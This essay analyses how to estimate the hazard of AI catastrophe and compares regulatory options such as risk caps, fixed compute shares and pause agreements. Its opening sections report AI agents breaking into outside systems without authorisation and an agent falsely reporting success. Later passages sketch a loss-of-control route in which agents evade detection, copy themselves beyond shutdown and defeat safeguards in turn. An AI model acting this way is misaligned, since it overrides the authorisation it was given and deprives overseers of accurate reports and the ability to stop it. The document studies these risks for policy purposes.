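During 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into outside computer systems without authorisation, including Hugging Face's in July. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes another case, which came to light in September, in which an OpenAI agent working on a research task broke into a national healthcare database in Australia. None of these cases was a catastrophe, but they are natural candidates for precursors to a loss of control.

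The rate of incidents in which AI agents take harmful actions that their operators did not intend is uncertain by a factor of hundreds. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list by the security company Manifold Security of 59 such incidents publicly reported between July 2025 and September 2026, or about four a month. But ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary of an Axios report on these investigations, describes the breaches more loosely as episodes of unexpected behaviour, so many may be far less serious than the public cases.

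The next table combines the 59 public incidents, or an illustrative 20,000 over the same 15 months, with two invented chances of escalation.

| Incidents in 15 months | Probability of catastrophe in a year, if 1 in 1,000 escalates | If 1 in 100,000 escalates |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.6% | 0.05% |
| 20,000 | Nearly 100% | 15% |

The absence of any catastrophe so far helps to rule out one cell. If 20,000 incidents had each carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would already be 20. The other three cells are compatible with the record, and they range from 0.05 to 15 percent.

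A longer list of incidents does not narrow this range by itself. With 59 incidents and no catastrophe, the rule of three puts the chance of escalation below about 1 in 20. With 20,000 incidents, it puts the chance below 1 in 6,667. Multiplying either bound by its own incident rate gives the same limit on the hazard, 0.2 a month, which is 3 divided by 15 months. To learn more about the hazard than can be inferred from 15 months without a catastrophe, an analyst must estimate the chance of escalation from something other than the absence of catastrophe.

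The observed incident rate also depends on how people look for incidents. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that British researchers counted 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during deliberately permissive cyber tests that involved real outside systems. Twice as many tests would probably have produced more such actions without making the agents any more dangerous. Stricter tests might have produced fewer, so the count cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary use. Incidents in ordinary use are easier to miss because fewer people are watching. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that an agent sometimes takes an unintended action and then reports that everything went fine.

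Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents on Manifold's list, so the most recent months will always appear to have fewer incidents than they did. Only 24 percent of the cases came with a full account of the root cause, and 12 percent with the exact model and version. By contrast, nuclear operators must report specified events whether or not the public has heard of them. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 such reports for 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24. The NRC also publishes a searchable database of every precursor since the programme began.

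Better reporting would improve estimates of the incident rate but would leave the chance of escalation unknown. Nuclear engineers can list the further failures that would turn an incident into a core meltdown and estimate the probability of most of them from experience with the equipment. Nobody has an equivalent list for an irreversible loss of control over AI. Such a loss might require agents to avoid detection, copy themselves to computers that their developers cannot switch off, and keep getting resources. Other routes are possible, and there is no record of how often each step succeeds.

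An analyst also cannot safely multiply the chances of these steps as if they were independent, because an agent skilled enough to defeat one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next. Pump failures are not linked by skill in this way.

Incidents also lose value as evidence as they age. When the NRC analysed events from 1982 and 1983 more than a decade later, it warned that changes in plant design and procedures might have made similar events much less likely or even impossible. AI developers replace their models far more often than utilities redesign reactors. A new safeguard may make last year's break-in impossible to repeat, or a more capable agent may turn a similar break-in into something worse.

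The incidents still rule out any model in which agents never act outside their authorisation, and they show that some safeguards fail in practice. They also show that whatever limited the damage in each case was sufficient at that level of capability. How much a modeller should raise the overall hazard estimate depends on how surprising the incidents were. A modeller who had already expected several such failures a month would have little reason to change the estimate.

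### Can survivors learn from surviving?

A more philosophical objection is that survivors will find no extinction-level disasters in their records, however high the hazard was, because such a disaster would have left nobody to record it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, make this argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. They suppose that an event has probability P in a given period and that humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that people exist afterwards, the probability that the event happened is

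PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 1/11, so survivors would find the event in their past 5.5 times less often than it occurs. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* addresses the same problem by looking for a bound on the rate of cosmic disasters that does not depend on our survival.

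Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors are likely to find few disasters in their past, but surviving for a long time is also much more probable if disasters are rare, and the two effects cancel. Suppose, for example, that there have been 11 periods with one eruption, which people survived, and that Q is 0.1.

| | If P is 1/2 | If P is 1/11 |
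|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

In the middle row alone, one eruption seems to favour the higher rate by about four to one. The record favours the lower rate by 72 to one once we include the chance of surviving at all. A coin that landed heads once in 11 flips would give the same ratio, so survivors can use the observed frequency as they would with a coin.

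Thomas supports this by imagining an observer on Mars who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She sees the same geological record as a person on Earth and can learn from it. If the person on Earth knows all the same facts, he differs only in knowing which of the two observers he is, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the person's estimate of the eruption rate. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejected the correction, though its author was "extremely uncertain".

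The reply relies on matching beliefs to known chances in normal situations, which Thomas prefers but accepts will be controversial. Some philosophers instead begin with a person who does not know who they are. Suppose one possible world contains 10 people and another contains 100, and a particular person exists in both. Learning that you are that person favours the smaller world by ten to one. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, so this reasoning could raise the estimated danger. However, it would also affect the observer on Mars, so it would not show that survivors are in a special position.

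Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose estimate of the natural extinction rate appeared earlier, state the objection formally. For a constant extinction rate μ, the likelihood that humanity survives until now is e^(−μt), where t is humanity's age, about 200,000 years. They worry that a species may need a long time before it can study its own past, so they test what happens if they take survival until then as given. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − s)), where s is humanity's age when people became able to study the record. If that happened only recently, the likelihood is close to 1 for every μ, and the record is as uninformative as the years before a capability threshold. Thomas objects that survival until s is also evidence, and that including it restores e^(−μt).

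This correction makes no difference for AI. People could study their past long before AI posed any danger, so all the years of AI hazard come after s and count in full. Under the more general argument, which takes our present existence as given, the absence of extinction would still not count as evidence, but we could learn from evidence about a loss of control that people survive, since they could be around to notice it.

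The philosophical dispute over whether survival is evidence also matters less when the record is short. In the example where the hazard is either zero or 0.2 a year, one safe year lowers the probability of the dangerous case from 50 to 45 percent if Thomas is right, and leaves it at 50 percent if survival is no evidence. This 5-point gap is much smaller than the differences that come from the shape of the hazard or the choice of expert.

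### Measurements that would narrow the parameters

Researchers can learn far more from frequent events than from the absence of a catastrophe. If testers observe 100 unauthorised actions in a known amount of agent work, they can estimate the rate of such actions to within about 20 percent. Such measurements are useful in a hazard model only if they separate the parameters that the model combines.

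| Unknown parameter | Useful measurement | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in hazard with capability | Unauthorised actions per thousand hours of agent work, with the same tests and safeguards for each new model | Whether catastrophe becomes more likely at the same rate |
| Split between state and step hazard | Incidents per month in an unchanged model, compared with incidents during training and early testing of its successor | Whether the most serious dangers follow the same pattern |
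| Value of safety research | Results for equally capable systems before and after a period of safety work | Whether the methods work on stronger systems |
| Chance of escalation | Contained exercises in which agents try to defeat several safeguards in turn | Routes that the exercise does not include |

Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. A repeated test could provide a substitute. If unauthorised actions fell from 10 percent of runs to 6 percent over six months of safety work, with capability unchanged, the monthly gain in safety knowledge would be ln(10/6)/6, or 0.085. This is close to the 0.086 that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example. The testers would have to keep the test secret from developers, because a lab could otherwise improve its score without making its systems safer elsewhere.

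Incident reports would also need to include the hours that agents worked without incident, the safeguards in force and the exact model. Researchers need the hours to calculate an incident rate and the model to plot that rate against capability. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities could serve as an imperfect template for these reports.

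The chance of escalation is harder to measure, but exercises could replace some of the guesswork. If an agent fails to defeat a safeguard in 300 independent attempts, the rule of three puts its chance of success below 1 percent. Because the same skills may defeat several safeguards, testers should try the second one only on runs in which an agent has already defeated the first. The number of runs needed grows quickly with each added safeguard. If one run in ten gets past each safeguard, 1,000 runs produce 100 tests of the second safeguard and only ten of the third.

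## Policy decisions based on uncertain hazards

Researchers have not yet made most of these measurements, and a government that wants to limit AI risk may have to act before they do. It could cap the hazard, weigh it against economic benefits, let the rules change as evidence arrives, or control how companies use their computing power. Each approach depends on different unknown numbers.

### A cap of 1 percent a month

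The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, a rule that each frontier company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk a month. The figure comes from its hypothetical 40 percent probability of takeover with regulation in place, which is equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Split equally among three companies, that is 0.170 each. Over 18 months, each company's share is about 0.95 percent a month, which rounds to 1 percent.

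But takeoff takes 18 months at full speed, and the cap is meant to slow companies down. If the slowdown added the full year that a rival would need to catch up, takeoff would last 30 months, and the same 40 percent total would allow each company only 0.57 percent a month.

The next table shows the probability of catastrophe if every company runs at a cap of 1 percent for the whole period.

| Number of companies | 18 months | 30 months | 60 months |
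|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| 3 | 42% | 59% | 83% |
| 5 | 59% | 78% | 95% |

A cap that slows development also lengthens the time during which companies may incur risk. New companies raise the total risk too, unless the regulator lowers every company's cap when one arrives.

In practice, companies might stay well below the cap in the early months. The Project expects less danger then, and would therefore set the monthly maximum above the average. How far above depends on another judgement about how the danger is spread over the takeoff period.

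A regulator could avoid the problem of duration by giving each company a total hazard budget of 0.170 for the whole takeoff period. Three companies would then create at most a 40 percent risk, however long the takeoff lasted. But the regulator would have to force any company that used up its budget to withdraw its dangerous systems, because their state hazard would otherwise continue.

The Project calls its threshold of one percent a month "enormously high". It notes that the US aviation regulator allows at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation limit, for a much worse event. The Project bases its target on what the United States could achieve alone, and doesn't argue that a risk of this size is acceptable.

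### Who would measure the hazard

No instrument measures existential risk, so the AI Futures Project proposes that the government appoint several outside assessors. Each would have the same access to a company's systems as an employee, and would estimate the risk the company creates over a specified future period. The estimates must cover future risk because nobody can correct an irreversible failure afterwards. A company would break the cap if a weighted average of the estimates exceeded it, and the weights would be the same for every company.

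Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percent. The average is 1.2 percent, which puts the company over the cap, although two of the three think it is well under. Without the most worried assessor, the average would be 0.3 percent. Because experts disagree so widely about AI risk, the choice of assessors could matter more than anything the company does.

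The Project lists several reservations of its own. The cap would require competent assessors, and the Project notes that METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no quantitative estimates. Companies would press assessors to find their systems safe. A government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a limit on computing power that applies equally to all companies. The cap would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low but might give them little reason to fund long-term safety research.

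Even so, the Project considers a risk cap the best regime in principle, because companies could meet it in whatever way reduced danger most. It proposes starting with simpler rules while the assessors prepare, and warns that a badly run cap could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. It drafted these proposals in about a week and describes them as tentative.

### A ceiling and a deadline together

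A government worried about a rival country would want to limit delay as well as danger. Gan asks whether it can guarantee limits on both. The hazard rate could not exceed 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent a month each, and no level of capability could arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

Whether both are possible depends on the productivity of safety research, meaning how much safety knowledge a month of it produces. Gan measures productivity relative to the value fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, and finds a minimum in four steps:

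1. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable system would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge must therefore reach ln 57, or 4.05, which is 5.8 halvings of the hazard.
2. At the fitted productivity, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research gains 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months.
3. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 4.05/0.236, or 17.2 months.
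4. The takeoff period can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The lab therefore needs a productivity of at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

If safety research is less productive than that, a lab cannot keep both promises under any plan. Even 0.57 is too generous, because a lab that always used all its computing power for safety research would never develop anything.

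Gan then gives a plan that does work. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can follow its original development path a year late using 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30. The lab can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a workable plan exists.

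At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure assumes the higher, fitted productivity. Full speed would also be more dangerous if research were less productive, and Gan puts its risk at 93.5 percent at half the fitted productivity. At 0.69, the plan therefore reduces risk by more than the two published figures suggest, if the rest of the scenario is right.

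The 8 percent risk comes from the plan, not the ceiling. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would meet both the ceiling and the deadline but give a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan also simulates a lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling and then does just enough to stay there. At the fitted productivity, this lab also meets both limits, but its risk is 64.5 percent. A regulator who announced only the ceiling and the deadline could not tell the public which of these risks to expect.

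The plan also relies on early safety research still working on much stronger systems. If half of the knowledge from that research were lost over the takeoff period, the plan would need a productivity of 1.07, which is above the fitted value.

When safety research is weak, a ceiling can increase the total risk. Gan compares the ceiling with full speed, rescaling the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If safety research has a quarter of its fitted productivity, the simulated lab is 52 months late under the ceiling. Its monthly hazard stays low but lasts so long that the probability of catastrophe reaches 95 percent.

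At half the fitted productivity, whether the ceiling appears to help depends on whether the hazards are rescaled. If they are, the ceiling raises the risk from 75 to 82 percent. If the dangers of the systems themselves stay as they were, weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent. In both cases, the lab misses the deadline by more than a year.

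### If AI is less dangerous than assumed

Gan reports that the minimum productivity of 0.57 and the workable 0.69 stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75. This is because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the danger, so the final system still exceeds it 57-fold. With a full-speed risk of 10 percent, the ceiling falls to 0.0037 a month, or about 0.12 percent per company. A government that lowered its risk estimate from 75 to 10 percent would therefore have to adopt a cap thirteen times stricter to get the same result.

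A government with a cap already in law would more likely leave it unchanged. Gan does not study that case, but the result can be calculated from the published formulas. A 10 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, about a thirteenth of the original 1.386. The final state hazard falls in proportion, from 2.82 to 0.214 a month. That is 4.4 times a ceiling of 0.0492, so the lab needs ln 4.4 of safety knowledge, or about 1.47. At the fitted productivity, this takes 6.2 months instead of 17.2.

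The next table repeats this calculation for other levels of risk.

| Full-speed risk | Gan's rescaled ceiling (per month) | Minimum learning time, ceiling kept at 0.0492 | Minimum productivity, ceiling kept at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 10.5 months | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 6.2 months | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 3.2 months | 0.11 |

With a fixed ceiling, the judgement about danger matters a great deal. A regulator who could rule out productivity below 0.3 would have to give up one of the promises if the full-speed risk were 75 percent, but might be able to keep both if it were 10 percent.

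The learning time depends on the logarithm of the hazard, so it falls less steeply than the danger. Each halving of the final system's danger shortens it by the same 2.9 months, and a somewhat stricter ceiling likewise adds little time. Under the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1 percent per company, the minimum learning time in the 75 percent scenario would be 19.3 months, two months longer than under Gan's ceiling.

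### Comparisons that survive a change in the numbers

Some policy questions have the same answer at every level of danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines where a lab should get extra computing power for safety research. Taking it from customers reduces their services now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when research ends and its computing power goes to customers.

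Whether customers or capability research are the better source of computing power for safety research depends on how much of the lab's computing power customers could use after the takeoff period. In the main scenario, taking it from customers is better if they could use more than 63.5 percent, and taking it from capability research is better otherwise. The next table shows how this threshold and the remaining risk change with the assumed danger. The remaining risk is for a plan that takes computing power only from customers and does most of its safety research early.

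| Full-speed risk | Dividing line | Risk with the customer-funded plan |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63.5% | 51% |
| 25% | 63.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 63.5% | 2.6% |

Reducing every hazard by the same proportion reduces the value of both sources of computing power by that proportion, so their relative value doesn't change. Two officials who strongly disagree about the size of the risk could therefore still agree on who should pay.

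Other inputs do change the answer. If a lab devotes more than 64 percent of its computing power to capability research, slowing that research loses so little time that it is the better source of computing power, regardless of how much customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. That spending also covered free users and internal work, so the research share could still be below 64 percent. An auditor could determine the research share, which nobody can do for the probability of catastrophe.

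A ranking of policies can stay the same when the level of danger changes, yet change when the model includes a rival country. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a risk ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, and a rule that labs may use only older models for AI research lowers it to 68 percent. If a rival keeps racing, the total risk from both countries is 80 percent with neither rule, 97 percent with the ceiling, and 87 percent with the older-model rule.

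Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to reach the same level. By contrast, a rule that holds capability research to 5 percent of computing power and safety research to 25 percent lowers the total risk to 41 percent. The AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late is reasonable for a country without a rival, but it could backfire in this scenario.

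### How long could an agreement last?

If both countries paused, neither would gain on the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long such an agreement could last when either side might secretly resume development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheated, the faster it could close the same capability gap. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the leader less time to detect the cheating and respond.

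Countries need more monitoring to deter cheating when they have less time to respond to it. In the paper's example, the required monitoring effort is 0.383 divided by the response time in months, and each unit of effort lowers a country's payoff by 27. Before subtracting monitoring, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country and having no agreement is worth 1, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5. Monitoring reaches that limit when the response time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

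How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the invented costs and benefits. It can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it can never begin if monitoring costs twice as much. The decline in response time is more robust, because it holds as long as computing power grows and the other inputs stay fixed. Negotiators therefore have reason to plan for stronger monitoring later in a pause.

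The example assumes milder dangers than the 75 percent scenario. Under the scenario's own risks, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than resume development in response to cheating. Its threat to resume would not be credible until 6.1 months of safety research had made a race less deadly, so the agreement would be sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, the threat would be credible from the first day, but the countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement could last only until month 0.1.

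### Weighing growth against risk

A risk cap takes the tolerable level of danger as given. The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, derives it from what people would gain. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as society uses it, and each year of use carries a hazard δ of human extinction. When society stops, growth and danger both end. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

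g > δ · v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is what people gain from the year, and the right side is what they can expect to lose.

Jones takes v to be about 6 today. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, society should not use it when the hazard is above about 1.7 percent a year. Below that, society should keep using AI until people are rich enough for v to reach g/δ. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table applies Jones's formula to several values of γ, including the 1.5 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use.

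| γ | Years of use at a 1% yearly hazard | Total risk accepted | Years of use at a 0.5% hazard | Total risk accepted | Most risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 140 | 50% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 8% | 20 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 11 | 5% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 5.7 | 3% | 8% |

The hazard and the growth rate are the same down each column, but the acceptable risk ranges from 2 to 33 percent at a 1 percent hazard. Knowing the hazard exactly would therefore still leave a large disagreement about policy. When γ is above 1, consumption can make people only so much better off, so no amount of wealth justifies a very large chance of extinction. Jones finds that people should accept more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

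The AI Futures Project's cap looks very high by this standard. Three companies, each creating a 1 percent risk a month, produce a combined hazard of 0.36 a year. With v at 6, another year of use would be worthwhile only if consumption grew almost ninefold that year. Most of the benefits might come after the danger had passed. The last column is a fairer comparison in that case, but a total risk of 40 percent is still acceptable only in its first row.

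Jones's simple model also assumes that stopping ends the danger. If existing systems remain dangerous, a society that stops still faces the state hazard but gives up the growth, so the formula can give the wrong stopping date.

### Limits that respond to evidence

A regulator who does not trust any estimate of the hazard could choose the rule whose worst-case outcome is least bad. *Technology Speed Limits*, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, applies this idea to a technology whose dangers society is still discovering. According to Gan's summary, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways society might learn about those dangers.

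Society might learn about the dangers of AI by using it or by waiting and studying it. If only use reveals the dangers, a permanent pause would mean giving up the benefits and learning nothing. Unlimited speed would do badly if the dangers become clear with time, because the warning might come too late. An adaptive limit lets the regulator slow development after bad news and loosen the limit after good news, without first deciding which way society will learn.

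The regulator still has to decide what evidence justifies raising the limit. Suppose a careless regulator starts by limiting capability growth to one unit a year and raises the limit by 20 percent after every year without a catastrophe. Capability then reaches level 10 in about six years instead of ten. If danger begins at level 10, the regulator learned nothing about it from the safe years, and the rule brought it forward by about four years. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is different, but this example shows why an adaptive limit for AI would need better evidence than the absence of disaster.

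A worst case also depends on which possibilities the regulator considers. If those possibilities include a technology so dangerous that any use is fatal, the safest rule is never to use it. Someone has to judge that this possibility is too improbable to include.

### Fixed shares of computing power

The most practical option may be to regulate something that auditors can count. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the Project would also require companies to publish the safety work. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would then pay the full cost while its competitors also got the results.

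A risk ceiling keeps the hazard below a known level, but nobody knows how long development will take. A fixed allocation makes the dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of these minimum shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with each dangerous system.

Gan compares six rules under ten assumptions about safety research and about danger after the takeoff period. The next table gives the results for four of them. All figures are percentage points of catastrophe risk. The last column, calculated from Gan's results, shows how far each rule can fall short of the best of the six.

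| Rule | Reduction in the main scenario | Smallest reduction in any of the ten | Largest shortfall from the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 5.5 |
| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 9.9 |
| Computing power moved from customers to safety | 29.1 | 7.4 | 31.4 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 82.5 |

A regulator who wants the best result in the worst case should choose the pause, which reduces risk by at least 20.8 points. A regulator who wants to avoid a choice that later looks badly mistaken should choose the minimum shares, which are never more than 5.5 points behind the best rule. Both regulators use the same model and ten cases, and neither has to say how likely each case is. The ceiling does badly by both standards because it can leave a lab in a dangerous position for years when safety research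 is weak.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses the second standard to choose fixed shares before anyone knows how productive safety research is. At the main budget for lost customer services, the chosen rule is within 0.15 points of the rule a fully informed regulator would choose from the same set, as long as safety research does not speed up capability research. If it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points. A regulator making this decision would gain more from learning whether safety research speeds up capability research than from measuring precisely how productive safety research is.

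The approaches therefore need different information.

| Approach | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|
| Monthly risk ceiling | Each company's current hazard, and a minimum productivity for safety research if there is also a deadline |
| Weighing growth against risk | The hazard, the growth AI would bring, the value of life and how quickly extra consumption loses its value |
| Adaptive speed limit | How to judge the danger from new evidence, and which possibilities to guard against |
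| Fixed shares of computing power | How companies use their computing power, and whether safety research also improves capability |

The last row lists the only requirements that auditors could largely meet today. That is a good argument for starting with fixed shares, although it doesn't show that they would keep anyone safe.

### The charge of false precision

The economist Robert Pindyck made a general case against relying on models like these in *Climate Change Policy* (2013), which examined models that estimate the economic damage from global warming. He argued that their builders could choose important inputs almost at will and had neither theory nor data to support their formulas for damage at high temperatures. The models also provided little information about a climate catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the problem. In his view, they gave a false impression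 of knowledge and precision.

The criticism applies with more force to AI. Climate modellers have measurements of temperature and past damage, whereas a hazard model of AI catastrophe consists almost entirely of the part that Pindyck said nobody could model. Doubling one invented cost changes the result from an agreement that can last 18.9 months to one that cannot begin, yet an official who reads the 18.9-month figure might reasonably assume it is accurate to within a month or two.

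Defenders of such models reply that every policy rests on assumptions, and that explicit ones can be compared and tested. Someone who argues in words that a one-year delay is long enough also makes assumptions about the hazard and safety research, but critics cannot easily identify them. Gan publishes the formulas, so anyone can check what happens when the ceiling stays fixed and the danger falls. Readers can also calculate that a 1 percent cap allows a much larger total risk if takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18.

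This defends the calculations well, but the headline numbers less well. Critics can test some assumptions, such as how fast computing power grows or how labs divide it, but not the 75 percent figure. Most people who see a headline number will also never rerun the model.

Pindyck suggested relying instead on rough judgements about plausible catastrophic outcomes. This would avoid false precision, but a panel of experts could still agree to cap the risk at "about 1 percent a month" without noticing that the total risk depends on the number of months. They would still need to calculate the total and report it no more precisely than their judgement allows.

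### What a decision-maker should ask to see

Before relying on a hazard model, an official could ask its builder for the following:

- **The total behind a monthly figure.** The builder should state the event, the number of companies and the number of months, and recalculate the total for a period lengthened by the policy itself.
- **The source of each input.** A table should separate measurements, expert judgements, assumptions and fitted parameters. If the risk comes from a panel, it should show each assessor's estimate as well as the average.
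- **A test with the policy held fixed.** The builder should change the assumed danger while leaving the proposed cap alone. If the cap changes too, the result answers a different question.
- **The assumptions that reverse the advice.** For each one, the builder should give the value at which another policy becomes better, and say whether anyone could measure it. The 64 percent share for capability research is an example.
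- **A case in which the policy does harm.** For a risk ceiling, this would include weak safety research and a rival that keeps racing.
- **The cost over more than one period.** An official who sees only the five-year cost of Gan's workable plan would not expect customers to go without AI services for the first 30 months.
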